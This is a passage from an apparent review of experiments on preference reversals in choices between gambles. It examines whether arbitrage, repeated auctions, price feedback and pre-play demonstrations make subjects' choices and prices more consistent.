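
Subjects knew beforehand that they would have to make any trade that matched their answers. A "fair" price, unlike a minimum selling price, should apply to both buying and selling. But a subject could take "fair" to mean the bet's average payout, which may differ from what the bet is worth to her.

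Suppose a subject prefers the P-bet but prices it at $3 and the $-bet at $5. She loses $2 and sees the pair again. If she lowers the $-bet's price to $4 and changes nothing else, she loses another $1. She can end the trades by lowering the $-bet's price below $3, raising the P-bet's price above the $-bet's, or saying that she prefers the $-bet after all.

### How quickly the reversals stopped

On the first pair, 29 of the 83 subjects reversed. They needed an average of 1.7 arbitrage rounds before their answers agreed.

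Subjects may not have learned as fast as this suggests, because the procedure ended at the first consistent set of answers, which a subject could give by luck. Someone who chose and priced by tossing coins would be consistent half the time, so after a first reversal she would need two rounds on average. Someone who learned nothing from her losses and had a 35% chance of reversing each time she saw the pair would need an average of 1/(1 − 0.35), or about 1.5 rounds.

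The average also implies that people who had just lost money on a pair reversed on it again about 40% of the time. The 29 subjects averaged 1.7 rounds each, or about 49 in total, and answered the same questions again after each round. Each subject's last set of answers was consistent, which accounts for 29 of the repeats, so the other 20 or so were new reversals. The whole group had reversed 35% of the time when they first saw a pair.

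Whether 40% is high or low depends on what these 29 people would have done without the trades. Many would have corrected themselves anyway if their answers were slips, but if they were firmly attached to those answers, most would have repeated them, and 40% is a large improvement.

Evidence from other experiments favours firm attachment. Most of the men in Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment reversed every time they chose the P-bet. In the third, 37% of the final responses were still reversals after subjects had answered everything three times, so repetition without trading losses had not made those subjects consistent. Chu and Chu's subjects therefore probably did learn something from the trades, but the figure of 1.7 rounds is poor evidence of this because there was no comparison group that saw the same pair again without losing money.

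### From the first pair to the third

Loomes and colleagues are more interested in whether people can apply the lesson to new tasks. Braga gives enough detail to follow each group of subjects through all three pairs. The table counts only a subject's first answers to each pair, before any trades on it.

| First pair | Second pair | Subjects | Reversed on the third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | Reversed | 5 | 0 |
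| Reversed | Consistent | 24 | 0 |
| Consistent | Reversed | 11 | 1 |
| Consistent | Consistent | 43 | 6 |
| | Total | 83 | 7 |

Adding up the reversals on each pair gives the overall rates:

- First pair: 29 of 83, or 35%.
- Second pair: 5 + 11 = 16 of 83, or 19%.
- Third pair: 0 + 1 + 6 = 7 of 83, or 8%.

Braga writes that the design "made preference reversal disappear altogether", which is a little too strong because seven people still reversed on the last pair. The word "subsidence" in Chu and Chu's title is more accurate. But the remaining 8% may be close to what careless slips alone would produce. In Grether and Plott's paid group, non-standard reversals, which Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed to carelessness or a change of strategy, alone made up 8% of responses. Braga's counts for Chu and Chu do not separate standard from non-standard reversals, so we cannot tell from them whether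 the usual imbalance between the two had gone.

The trades are only one possible reason for the fall from 35% to 8%. Subjects were also getting used to the task, and some pairs may have produced reversals more readily than others, as Harrison's matched and unmatched pairs did. If all of Chu and Chu's subjects saw the pairs in the same order, and the first pair was the most likely to produce reversals, the rate would have fallen even if nobody had learned anything. Braga does not report the order. Varying the order across subjects would remove this problem.

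### Did losing money make the difference?

Practice and differences between the pairs should affect both people who had lost money and people who had not. Comparing the two groups is therefore one way to look for a separate effect of the trades.

Before the third pair, 40 subjects had been through at least one arbitrage round. One of them (2.5%) reversed on that pair, compared with six (14%) of the 43 who had never lost anything. Braga reports that Chu and Chu concluded that arbitrage reduces reversals and that the learning lasts.

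The difference looks large but rests on only seven reversals. If those seven had been scattered at random among the 83 subjects, the group of 40 would have had one or none about 7% of the time. The groups barely differed on the second pair, where five of the 29 people who had lost money on the first pair reversed (17%), as did 11 of the 54 who had not (20%).

Chu and Chu's subjects lost money because they reversed, and not because they were randomly assigned to, so those who lost money may already have differed from the rest. The most likely difference is that people who reverse once are more inclined to do it again. If so, and if the trades had no effect, the subjects who had lost money should have reversed more often than the rest on later pairs. They reversed slightly less often on the second pair and much less often on the third, so comparing the two groups directly may understate the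 trades' effect.

A rough calculation shows how large the understatement could be. Suppose that the trades taught people nothing, that the first two pairs were equally likely to provoke reversals, and that each person had a fixed chance of reversing, which was high for some people and low for others. About as many people should then have reversed only on the first pair as only on the second. Eleven people reversed only on the second pair, so of the 29 who reversed on the first, about 11 should have reversed only on that pair. The other 18 or so should have reversed on both pairs, but only five people did.

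Practice or a less provocative second pair could account for part of that shortfall. Neither would explain why people who were more inclined to reverse did so no more often than everyone else. But perhaps they were not more inclined to reverse. If all 83 subjects had the same chance of reversing on a given pair and the trades had no effect, the two groups should have reversed about equally often on the second pair, as they did. The results for the second pair therefore fit two accounts:

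- People differed in how inclined they were to reverse, and the trades cancelled out the difference.
- People were all much alike, and the trades did nothing.

The third pair favours the first account, because if people were all alike, both groups should again have reversed equally often. Lichtenstein and Slovic's persistent reversers also make it hard to believe that people are all alike. Together these are decent evidence that the trades had an effect, but they don't measure its size.

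Selection could also have worked in Chu and Chu's favour. A person usually has to choose the P-bet in order to reverse, and different pairs may lead different people to choose it. Suppose the P-bet in the third pair appealed mainly to people who had chosen the $-bet in the first two. Those people would have had few earlier chances to reverse, so most of them would never have lost money. The group that had never lost money would then reverse more often on the third pair, even if losing money had taught the others nothing.

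Random assignment would have dealt with both kinds of selection. Each time a subject reversed, the experimenters could have tossed a coin to decide whether to trade with her or go on to the next pair. Everyone in the comparison would then have reversed, but only some would have lost money. This would still have measured the effect of the whole procedure rather than the effect of losing money alone. Subjects who lost money also answered the same questions at least twice, and they could tell from seeing the pair again that something was wrong with their first answers.

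### Bets that nobody played

Braga mainly objects that subjects had no chance of playing the bets, so it made no difference to them which bet they preferred. A subject could have protected herself without reading the odds, for example by always choosing the bet on the left and pricing it a dollar above the other.

The objection matters most for what people did after a loss. The subject who preferred the P-bet but priced it at $3 and the $-bet at $5 could stop the trades by changing either her choice or a price. She should change a price if she really would rather play the P-bet, and her choice if her prices reflect what the bets are worth to her. Either change protected her money equally well, so her final answers do not show whether she had worked out which bet she wanted or had only learned to make her answers match.

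One reply is that people do not seem to answer arbitrarily just because they will not play the bets. In Braga's breakdown of Grether and Plott's results, the two kinds of reversal together made up 34.7% of responses in the group with flat pay and 34.8% in the group that could play for real money. Chu and Chu's subjects reversed at nearly the same rate, 34.9%, on their first pair. So the lack of real play alone is unlikely to have caused the later fall in reversals.

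Chu and Chu's subjects also had no financial reason to lie about which bet they preferred. Since no consistent set of answers cost them money, a subject who wanted to be truthful could report her real preference and then change her prices to match. If most people answer truthfully when it costs them nothing, many of the consistent answers may have been sincere.

The reply is more convincing for the answers people gave before they lost any money than for their later answers. In an ordinary unpaid experiment, a subject has no reason to care whether her answers agree, so she can say whatever seems right. After an arbitrage round, doing so has just cost her money, and she can easily avoid losing more by putting a higher price on whichever bet she chose. The reported results don't show how many people did this.

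Berg and colleagues' subjects played one of their decisions for real and still reversed less often after arbitrage, so some improvement is possible when the bets matter. The effect was weaker than in Chu and Chu's experiment, whose subjects may have found it easier to become consistent because they had no stake in the bets. But Berg and colleagues' subjects also went through only one arbitrage round per reversal before they answered again, long after giving most of the answers that had cost them money, and that could explain the difference just as well.

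Chu and Chu could have answered part of the objection by letting each subject play one of her chosen bets at the end. A subject who preferred the P-bet would then have had a reason not to switch her choice merely to stop the trades. She would still have had little reason to price the bets accurately, since she would lose money to arbitrage only if her prices were in the wrong order. To make the size of her prices matter too, Chu and Chu would have needed something like the BDM sales they had removed.

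The missing bets also limit what can be learned about markets from the experiment. Braga accepts that arbitrage strongly influences people who care mainly about market values, such as currency traders. Chu and Chu's subjects were in much the same position as a trader who buys yen to sell them again, since they could only buy, swap and sell their bets. Braga doubts that arbitrage has a similar influence on consumers, who buy things based on how much they personally value them. He concludes that the experiment provides no evidence that market environments reduce preference reversals.

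The same difficulty applies to the improvement from one pair to the next. For each of the three pairs, subjects chose one bet and priced both, so a subject who had learned to price her chosen bet higher could do so on every new pair without working out what either bet was worth to her.

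## Testing whether the lesson carries over to new decisions

Someone who has just lost $2 on a pair of bets can avoid losing again by remembering that pair and answering differently. Chu and Chu's subjects seem to have learned more than this, but always pricing the bet they chose above the other would have protected them on every pair. To find out whether people learn anything more general than that rule, an experimenter has to change the task or remove the threat of losing money.

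The paper *Preference Discovery* distinguishes learning about objective circumstances from learning about one's own tastes. Braga and Starmer had called these "institutional learning" and "value learning" in 2005. A subject who learns that the experimenter will charge her for conflicting answers has learned about the experiment, which gives her no reason to answer differently where nobody trades against her. If she learns instead that a long shot isn't worth $5 to her, she should price it lower everywhere.

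After paying $5 for the $-bet and getting back $3 for the P-bet, a subject could draw at least four lessons, and they predict different behaviour in new tasks:

| What she has learned | New pair, trades possible | New pair, no trades | Long shot priced on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answers to change on this pair | No change | No change | No change |
| That conflicting answers cost money here | Fewer reversals | No change | No change |
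| Always to price the chosen bet higher | Fewer reversals | Fewer reversals | No change |
| That long shots are worth less than she thought | Fewer standard reversals | Fewer standard reversals | Lower price |

Chu and Chu's later pairs test only the predictions in the first column. Testing the other two columns requires tasks in which subjects lose no money by reversing, or in which they make no choice that a price could contradict.

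### From money to grizzly bears

Environmental economists had a practical reason to run such tests. They often use surveys to find out what people would pay for things nobody sells, such as cleaner air or the protection of a species. A respondent who contradicts herself loses nothing, since no trader can take advantage of her answers. Ehmke and Shogren (2008), in *Experimental methods for environment and development economics*, argue that people become more rational when other people or institutions reward consistent choices and punish inconsistent ones. They think doubts about human rationality matter more where this pressure is missing. If people were consistent only under such pressure, their survey answers about the environment would stay unreliable even if they made consistent choices in markets.

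Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, tested whether coherence could spread from a setting with this pressure to one without it. Their subjects worked in two parallel settings, one where the experimenters used arbitrage against people who reversed and one where they did not. Some of the tasks without arbitrage were hypothetical, and some used lotteries over environmental experiences instead of money. For example, a subject might compare a good chance of seeing an elk with a small chance of seeing a grizzly bear.

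Reversals also became less common in the setting without arbitrage. Cherry and colleagues call this a rationality spillover, and they found it even when the choices were hypothetical and the prizes were environmental experiences.

The result is evidence against the two narrowest lessons in the table. Subjects who priced a chance of seeing a bear could not have been repeating corrected answers to a familiar pair of money bets. They also could not lose money in the hypothetical tasks, so a subject who cared only about avoiding losses in the experimenter's trades could have kept reversing there.

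It also makes it less likely that subjects learned the more sophisticated lesson of calculating expected values. Someone who had lost money on ordinary bets might have started doing this, and both bets in a typical pair have an expected value of about $3.85. But a bear sighting has no dollar value until the subject supplies one, so whatever lesson people carried over must have been usable without a given sum of money.

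But a subject who had just adopted the rule of pricing her chosen lottery higher could apply it to the bear lotteries as easily as to the dollar lotteries. Running the settings in parallel makes this more plausible, because someone who has to choose and price carefully in one task saves effort by answering the other in the same way, even if she knows that nobody will trade on it. The spillover may therefore have been a habit that lasted only while the two tasks ran side by side.

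### Which answer people changed

A subject who chose the P-bet but priced it at $3 and the $-bet at $5 can become coherent by changing her choice or either price. Subjects mostly kept their choices and changed their prices. Cherry and colleagues observed that people stopped reversing by lowering their stated values, and Loomes and colleagues say that learning mainly lowered the price of the $-bet.

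This fits the reaction of Lichtenstein's student, who first offered to reconsider his price for the $-bet and still preferred to play the P-bet. Most people probably find it easier to choose between two bets than to name an exact price for one, so they may be less committed to the price than to the choice.

The design of the bets also steers people towards this correction. The subject could remove the conflict by pricing the P-bet above $5, but its top prize is only $4. Loomes and colleagues point out that a P-bet has a narrower range of believable prices than a $-bet, whose large prize makes both high and low prices plausible. Once a subject has decided to keep her choice, lowering the $-bet's price is often the only sensible change. The finding is therefore better evidence about whether people revise their choices or their prices than about why they changed one price and not the other.

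The order of the trades could also matter. In the version described earlier, the subject first pays $5 for the $-bet and ends by receiving $3, so she would naturally conclude that she paid too much. If the trader instead began by buying a P-bet from her for $3, she might feel that she had sold it for too little. An experimenter could test this by running the same round from different starting points, using bets whose prices can rise or fall.

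Lower prices do not necessarily remove reversals. If the subject becomes cautious and cuts both her prices by 40%, she prices the P-bet at $1.80 and the $-bet at $3. She would now lose $1.20 in an arbitrage round instead of $2, but she still reverses. If she instead takes a dollar off each price, she still loses the full $2. She becomes coherent only if she cuts the $-bet's price enough to bring it below the P-bet's.

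Marking down every $-bet would not help everyone either. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, subjects gave 441 standard and 32 non-standard reversals, or 473 in all. Suppose they had all cut their prices for the $-bets until every P-bet had the higher price. The 441 standard reversals would have disappeared, but the 477 responses in which someone chose the $-bet and priced it higher would have become non-standard reversals. The total would have risen to 509.

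A smaller cut would produce fewer non-standard reversals, particularly if people who choose the $-bet tend to price it well above the P-bet. Even so, an experimenter who suspects that subjects have merely learned to distrust long shots should look at the pairs on which they chose the $-bet. Subjects who understand that their choices and prices have to agree will still price the $-bet higher on those pairs, but non-standard reversals should increase if subjects are marking down all long shots.

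### Teaching the money pump without taking money

Berg and colleagues could not separate the effect of losing money from the effect of seeing one's answers conflict. Cherry and Shogren (2007), in *Rationality Crossovers*, taught some subjects about money pumps through hypothetical examples, without taking any money from them. Economists call such communication "cheap talk", meaning it has no direct effect on anyone's earnings.

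Loomes and colleagues reported that the effects earlier experimenters had found with real losses also appeared in this version. Subjects who had only heard about the trades reversed less often in later tasks, mainly because they priced the $-bet lower. For many people, seeing how someone could take their money seems to be enough to make them more consistent, even if they lose none.

It does not follow that real losses add nothing. They might make more people change their answers, or make the change last longer, even if an example is enough to start it. Only a comparison of the sizes of the two effects would settle this, with subjects assigned at random to an explanation or to real trades. The most informative version would have four groups:

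- One group sees the trades and loses money.
- One group sees the trades but keeps its money.
- One group loses the same money through a deduction that nobody explains.
- One group neither sees the trades nor loses anything.

If only the explanation reduces reversals, the two groups that see the trades should improve equally and the unexplained deduction should have no effect. If the pain of losing makes people think harder, even an unexplained loss might reduce reversals a little. The deduction would have to depend on a subject's reversals, as the losses in arbitrage do, or it would penalize subjects with consistent preferences as often as those who reverse.

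Two of the eleven men Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed refused to change their answers, which suggests that explanations do not persuade everyone. Unlike in Cherry and Shogren's experiment, the interviewer asked each man to withdraw an answer he had already given and defended. Subjects who hear an example and then face new lotteries can give different answers without admitting that they were wrong before.

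An explanation can also influence people in a way that has little to do with understanding. If an experimenter tells a story in which someone loses money by putting a high price on a $-bet, the listener may take it as a hint to name low prices. Real arbitrage gives the same hint but costs more. To check for this, an experimenter could tell some subjects about a trader exploiting a standard reversal and others about a trader exploiting a non-standard reversal, in which the P-bet has the higher price. Subjects who understand the general point should become more consistent after either story, whereas those following a hint should lower their prices for $-bets after the standard story and for P-bets after the non-standard one.

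### Lower prices for long shots elsewhere

Cherry and Shogren also asked subjects to value low-probability lotteries outside the reversal task. Loomes and colleagues report that subjects tended to value these lotteries less both after experimenters took their money by money-pumping and after experimenters only described how they could.

This result goes further than the spillover to bears, because a rule about matching prices to choices cannot explain it. A subject who prices one lottery by itself has no choice to match her price to. Only the last lesson in the table predicts that the price will fall. At least some subjects therefore seem to have changed how they value unlikely prizes, or how willing they are to name a high price for one.

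A drop in a subject's price for a lottery after the money pump shows that the experience affected her, but not that her new price is closer to what the lottery is worth to her. Take a lottery with a 1% chance of $200, which pays $2 on average. If she priced it at $6 before the money pump and $2 afterwards, she may have corrected an exaggeration. If she went from $2 to 50 cents, she may have become needlessly timid. Expected value is an imperfect standard, though, since a person who dislikes risk can reasonably price a lottery below its average payout.

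The difference matters for environmental policy, where many questions concern small chances of serious harm. Ehmke and Shogren list overestimating unlikely but severe events among the anomalies that weaken the case for relying on rational choice theory. If people overstate the value of avoiding such events, a lesson that lowers their answers could make those answers more accurate. But if people learn only to avoid giving high numbers, those with good reason to care about a small risk might lower their answers too. A lesson about unlikely prizes also might not carry over to unlikely harms.

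An experimenter could learn more by having subjects price long shots, near-certain wins and ordinary goods such as a mug, both before and after the arbitrage. If all the prices fell, subjects had probably become more cautious in general. If only the prices of long shots fell, subjects would appear to have learned something specific about long shots.

### Arbitrage inside a survey

Loomes and colleagues think these findings could matter for the design of surveys that ask people to value things. McIntosh (2014), in *Preference reversals*, proposed applying them by building arbitrage into a survey method called double-bounded dichotomous choice. The interviewer asks whether the respondent would pay a certain amount, then asks about a higher amount if she agrees or a lower one if she refuses. Her two answers place her value within a range without requiring her to think of a price.

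Reversals are harder to detect when respondents give ranges of value. Suppose a respondent prefers a reliable programme to protect a common bird over a programme with a small chance of bringing back a rare one. She would pay $40 but not $60 for the rare-bird programme, and $20 but not $30 for the common-bird programme. These answers contradict her choice, because they value the programme she rejected at over $10 more than the one she chose. But if her range for the common-bird programme had been $20 to $50, the two ranges would have overlapped, and the interviewer could not have told whether she had reversed. A reversal can be detected only when there is a gap between the ranges, and that gap is the least the conflict could cost her.

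Even a clear gap would not justify a real round of trades. The answers are buying prices, but the trader would also have to buy the reliable programme back from her, perhaps for much more than she would pay for it. An interviewer also can't sell one household the return of a rare bird and then buy it back. A survey could instead describe the trades or let respondents practise on money gambles before they reach the environmental questions. Cherry and Shogren's hypothetical examples make describing the trades look feasible, and the spillover that Cherry and colleagues found supports practising on gambles.

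A survey designer would still need to check that respondents' final answers are better, not just more consistent. A respondent can become consistent by lowering the value they put on the long shot until it ranks below the reliable programme, but a government might use that value to decide whether to fund the long shot.

### Same session, similar tasks

The experiments show that the lesson can carry over from money to bears and from real payments to hypothetical ones, but the new setting was otherwise similar to the old one. Subjects did the new tasks in the same session as the money pump and with the same experimenters. The tasks still involved choosing between lotteries and pricing them, or at least pricing unlikely prizes.

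Using the same experimenters makes it hard to tell whether subjects were answering for themselves or for the experimenters. Ehmke and Shogren discuss the Hawthorne effect, in which people behave differently because someone is observing them. A subject who has just watched an experimenter profit from her inconsistency knows what he is looking for, and may give him consistent answers about bears to avoid looking foolish, even though she can't lose money. Having a different experimenter present what seems to be an unrelated study would reduce this problem.

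These experiments also did not test subjects after a long delay, so they don't show how long a lesson from arbitrage lasts. Researchers could find out by retesting subjects like Chu and Chu's after some months, along with people who had answered the same questions without losing money.

Testing subjects on similar tasks doesn't show how general the lesson is. Someone who has learned to keep her preferences consistent might also be less likely to choose A over B, B over C and C over A, a cycle that a trader can exploit without asking for prices. But if she has learned only to distrust high prices for long shots, she would have no reason to improve. A test on such cycles would therefore distinguish these two lessons far better than another set of lotteries to price.

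Outside the laboratory, people may learn to avoid some offers rather than to make their preferences consistent. Loomes and colleagues suggest that simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by e-mail, probably protect people from confidence tricks more than consistent preferences do. Chu and Chu's subjects could not use a rule like that because they had to accept every trade that matched their answers. If they had been free to refuse, some might have learned to stop trading with the experimenter and kept their conflicting answers.

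## Comparing arbitrage with repetition, feedback and ordinary markets

Berg and colleagues' comparison group never faced arbitrage, but its reversals were still smaller in the second run. Repeating the tasks may therefore help by itself, and so may seeing how the bets turn out. Other experimenters have asked people to price the same bets five, six or ten times in auctions where nobody exploited their inconsistencies.

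### Five rounds of pricing

*Individual valuation, market valuation, and the preference reversal phenomenon* (MacDonald and Huth, 1989), an early study of this kind, repeated a second-price auction several times. In this auction, each seller names the lowest price she would accept, and the seller with the lowest price sells at the second-lowest. As in the BDM procedure, she does best by stating what the bet is worth to her. Opening prices produced reversals like Grether and Plott's, but the price gaps were significantly smaller with the final prices. A trader would therefore have earned less per reversal, even though these subjects had never faced arbitrage.

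Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, compared three ways of pricing a bet:

- In a second-price auction, groups of five submitted sealed prices. One subject sold her bet and the other four played theirs.
- In a clock auction, the price started at the bet's top prize and fell by five cents a second. Subjects dropped out when the price became too low for them. The last one left sold at the price at which the previous subject had dropped out, and the others played.
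- In the BDM procedure, each subject faced random offers alone.

Subjects priced each bet five times in a row, seeing the results as they went, and then chose once between the two bets. Cox and Grether paid some subjects according to their results and gave others a flat sum. Braga reports how often that choice conflicted with the first and fifth prices. The last column shows the share of all responses, calculated by multiplying his rates.

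| Procedure | Number of choices | Standard reversals, share of P-bet choices | Non-standard reversals, share of $-bet choices | All reversals, share of all choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction, paid | 60 | 75% → 28% | 8% → 33% | 48% → 30% |
| Second-price auction, flat pay | 20 | 36% → 27% | 44% → 33% | 40% → 30% |
| Clock auction, paid | 40 | 62% → 31% | 73% → 64% | 65% → 40% |
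| Clock auction, flat pay | 20 | 93% → 71% | 17% → 17% | 70% → 55% |
| BDM, paid | 20 | 73% → 40% | 11% → 0% | 45% → 20% |

The first BDM rates are based on 60 choices instead of 20. Braga reports 21.3% where the table has 27%, but three reversals out of 11 P-bet choices gives 27%, and no whole number of reversals out of 11 gives 21.3%.

The paid second-price auction attracted the most attention because the usual imbalance disappeared, going from 27 standard and 2 non-standard reversals to 10 and 8. Cox and Grether attributed this to a combination of repetition, feedback and market experience. Braga points out that repetition and feedback alone seem not to have been enough, because the BDM group had both and its remaining reversals were all standard.

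That contrast rests on only four reversals in the BDM group. Counting both kinds of reversal, BDM subjects reversed less often by the fifth round than subjects in any of the auctions. A trader can exploit either kind, so the auctions did not clearly reduce the opportunities for arbitrage more than plain repetition did.

Boredom may explain why the clock auction worked so poorly with flat pay. The price of a $-bet with a $16 prize took four minutes to fall to $4. Cox and Grether suggest that subjects with nothing at stake got tired of waiting and dropped out early, which the experimenters recorded as a high price.

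### How market prices can imitate learning

Cox and Grether also found that subjects tended to ask for more after seeing a high market price and for less after a low one. These prices gave them no information about the bets, whose odds and prizes they already knew. Loomes and colleagues call this drift of stated values toward earlier market prices "shaping", and it can make reversals disappear even if subjects haven't learned anything.

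Suppose five people sell both bets in repeated second-price auctions, where the second-lowest ask sets the market price. In the first round, that price is $3.00 for the $-bet and $3.40 for the P-bet. After each round, everyone moves her ask halfway toward the last market price. The seller who set the price keeps her ask the same because it already equals the price. The others move closer to it without crossing it, so both market prices stay the same in every round.

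| Seller | $-bet, round 1 | P-bet, round 1 | $-bet, round 5 | P-bet, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $2.00 | $3.20 | $2.94 | $3.39 |
| Ben | $3.00 | $3.40 | $3.00 | $3.40 |
| Cara | $5.00 | $3.60 | $3.13 | $3.41 |
| Dan | $7.00 | $3.80 | $3.25 | $3.43 |
| Eve | $9.00 | $3.90 | $3.38 | $3.43 |

The P-bet's prices hardly change because they started close together. The $-bet's prices started far apart, and most were well above the second-lowest, so they fall a long way. If Eve chose the $-bet and everyone else chose the P-bet, Cara and Dan start with standard reversals and end up coherent, while Eve starts out coherent but has a non-standard reversal by the fifth round. The example reproduces both changes in Cox and Grether's paid second-price auction.

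People sometimes follow irrelevant prices. In *Repeated Rounds with Price Feedback in Experimental Auction Valuation*, Corrigan, Drichoutis and colleagues (2011) describe an earlier experiment in which two of them planted bidders who made unusually high bids for a candy bar. Over ten rounds, the average bid rose by 96% with the planted bidders and by 3% without them. Loomes and colleagues cite an experiment in which sellers of coffee mugs lowered their asking prices when the second-lowest ask set the market price, and raised them when the ninth-lowest of ten did.

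A correlation between asks and earlier prices is weaker evidence. Corrigan and colleagues list other possible causes. Bidders may enjoy winning, stop caring because they have no chance of winning, or be learning that they gain nothing by misstating their values. Only the last would make later answers more accurate.

Shaping also can't easily account for all of Cox and Grether's results. Assuming no ties, subjects in the paid second-price auction priced the P-bet higher in 11 of 60 cases in the first round and 34 of 60 in the fifth. If these rankings had been unrelated to their choices, there would have been about 34 reversals in the first round and 29 in the fifth. There were 29 and 18. Individual prices therefore came to match individual choices better, which a general fall in $-bet prices would not explain. But subjects chose between the bets after pricing them, so some may have chosen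 the bet they had just priced higher.

In a buying auction, shaping should have the opposite effect. The second-highest bid sets the price, so shaping should raise bids, especially for $-bets, and create more standard reversals. Corrigan and colleagues disagreed about whether experimenters should reveal prices in such auctions, so they designed an experiment together to test the effect of doing so. In Athens, 71 students first chose between the bets in three pairs and then bid for all six bets in ten rounds. Everyone learned who had won each round, but only some learned the price.

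At first, students who saw prices reversed their preferences more often than those who did not. Reversals generally became less common over the rounds, and by the tenth the two groups reversed at almost the same rate. Repeated bidding seems to have reduced reversals, but revealing prices did not. Shaping doesn't explain the early difference well, because the groups' average bids did not separate until after the fourth round, when the difference in reversals was already shrinking. Corrigan and colleagues suspect that students who expected to see prices treated the auction as a game and experimented with their early bids.

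### Which mistakes does a market punish?

Loomes and colleagues wanted to know whether trading makes people more consistent once shaping is ruled out. They tested the market discipline hypothesis, which holds that people have consistent underlying preferences but make mistakes in reporting them, and correct only the mistakes that have cost them something.

Suppose the $-bet is worth $4 to a seller who asks $7 for it. If the market price is $5, she keeps the bet and misses a sale that would have left her $1 better off, so she has a reason to ask for less next time. If the market price is $3, she would have kept the bet even if she had asked for $4, so her mistake costs her nothing and the hypothesis does not predict that she will correct it. In an arbitrage round, by contrast, if she chose the P-bet and priced it at $3.60, she loses $3.40 whatever anyone else would pay.

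Market discipline should therefore work best on people whose asks or bids are close to the market price, since even a small mistake can lead them to make a bad trade or miss a good one. With enough repetition, the price should reflect what the item is truly worth to the person who sets it, even if other people's answers are still wrong.

Loomes and colleagues controlled for shaping in two ways. They used median-price auctions, so buyers and sellers both saw a price from the middle of their group instead of from one end. They also analysed the market prices, which shaping does not change, for the same reason as in the example above.

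Their 175 students traded in 33 groups of five or seven. The $-bet gave a 19% chance of £18 and the P-bet an 81% chance of £4; otherwise, the bets paid nothing. Each group bought and sold both bets in separate six-round auctions, without playing any bets between rounds. At the end, each student chose between the two bets.

| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between selling and buying prices in the market, $-bet | £1.65 | £0.20 |
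| Gap between selling and buying prices in the market, P-bet | £0.38 | £0.15 |
| Standard reversals, selling prices | 49 | 42 |
| Non-standard reversals, selling prices | 10 | 19 |
| Standard reversals, buying prices | 39 | 41 |
| Non-standard reversals, buying prices | 10 | 12 |

By the sixth round, neither gap between selling and buying prices differed significantly from zero, as the market discipline hypothesis predicts. But reversals did not become less common, going from 59 to 61 with selling prices and from 49 to 53 with buying prices. The imbalance between the two kinds of reversal shrank for sellers but remained large.

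Reversals also persisted among students whose prices were close to the market price, where market discipline should have been strongest. In the sixth round, 58 students asked for prices within 50 pence of the market price for both bets, and 17 of them made standard reversals while five made non-standard ones. Among the 62 students whose buying prices were that close, 13 made standard reversals and three made non-standard ones.

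The market prices suggest why one inconsistency faded and the other didn't. The $-bet's selling price was 62% higher than the P-bet's in the first round but only 27% higher by the sixth. Its buying price was 27% higher than the P-bet's in both rounds. Trading seems to have removed an extra markup that sellers put on the $-bet, but not the high value that buyers also put on it. Loomes and colleagues suggest that people stop making tactical bids once they understand the auction. But someone who values a bet by starting from its prize and adjusting too little may understand the auction and still value one bet too highly relative to the other, because nothing in the auction reveals the error.

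This experiment also measured buying prices, which the usual reversal experiments do not. On average, the students' buying price for the $-bet exceeded their selling price for the P-bet by 44 pence in round 1 (£3.93 against £3.49) and by 46 pence in round 6 (£3.61 against £3.15). A trader who sold a student the $-bet at the first price, swapped it for the P-bet and bought the P-bet back at the second price would earn the difference. The averages give only a rough idea of this profit, because they include students who chose the $-bet and would have refused the swap. But there is no evidence in them that six rounds of trading protected the students.

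Each student made only one choice, so the results do not show whether practice would have changed their choices. Loomes and colleagues argue that practice is unlikely to have reduced reversals, because people who chose between gambles many times in other experiments became more cautious. If these students had also become more cautious and chosen the P-bet more often, while keeping their prices the same, they would have made more standard reversals.

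### Learning from the gambles themselves

Cox and Grether's subjects played many of their bets, whereas Loomes and colleagues' students played none between rounds. Braga suggests that losing money on the bets might explain the auction results better than market experience does. With the usual pair of bets, a seller who asks too much for the $-bet will probably play it in all five rounds and lose money in three or four of them. Under BDM, with offers spread evenly up to $9.99, a subject who prices it at $5 plays it about half the time and loses only once or twice. Cox and Grether's analysis fits this explanation, since the amounts that subjects could lose affected their later prices but not their first ones.

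*Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones* (Braga, Humphrey and Starmer, 2009) tested both explanations in two experiments with repeated auctions. It found little evidence that subjects followed earlier prices, but strong evidence that they lowered their own prices after bad outcomes. The usual imbalance disappeared after a moderate number of rounds, and with further rounds non-standard reversals became more common than standard ones.

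Someone who plays the usual $-bet five times has a 99.7% chance of losing at least once, compared with 13% for the P-bet. If she lowers her price after every loss, her price for the $-bet will soon drop below her price for the P-bet, and it can keep falling. She knew the odds from the start, so a loss is no reason to think the bet is worse than described. She may learn from losing how much she dislikes it, but then her price should settle down and her choice should agree with it. The mirror-image reversals suggest that many subjects were instead reacting to their latest results.

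Playing the bets can also preserve an inconsistency that trading would otherwise remove. In *An Experimental Investigation of the Impact of Experience on Loss Aversion*, Lindsay (2008) found that the gap between buying and selling prices for lotteries shrank over repeated rounds if nobody played the lotteries between rounds, but persisted if people saw the results each time.

Experimenters can let subjects see how the bets turn out without risking anything by playing the bets first. In *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Kim and Hoffman (2018) played each of the usual bets ten times in front of 42 subjects by drawing numbered balls. The subjects wrote down the results before choosing or pricing any bets. Another 35 subjects answered without a demonstration. Leaving out ties, standard reversals made up 56% of P-bet choices without the demonstration (9 of 16) and 27%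 with it (7 of 26). If the demonstration had no effect, a reduction at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Non-standard reversals were rare in both groups, so the demonstration did not produce the opposite pattern that Braga and colleagues found.

But the subjects who chose the P-bet became more consistent by pricing the P-bet higher, whereas people had lowered their prices for the $-bet after arbitrage. Their average price for the P-bet was $3.94 without the demonstration and $5.16 with it, although the bet could never pay more than $4. Their average price for the $-bet was $4.26 without the demonstration and $4.41 with it. These averages include a few people with muddled answers, whom Kim and Hoffman sometimes recorded at the maximum price of $9.99, but the researchers say that leaving them out does not change their general findings. A trader could take no money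 from someone who chose the P-bet and gave the two average prices recorded with the demonstration, but that person would refuse to sell the P-bet for $5.

The result also depended on how subjects stated their prices. In the published experiment, they marked whether they would sell at each price on a list. An earlier version, *The Role of Pre-play Learning in Understanding and Eliminating the Preference Reversal* (Kim and Hoffman, 2015), includes a group that watched the demonstration but used the original BDM procedure. In that group, 15 of the 37 people who chose the P-bet still reversed.

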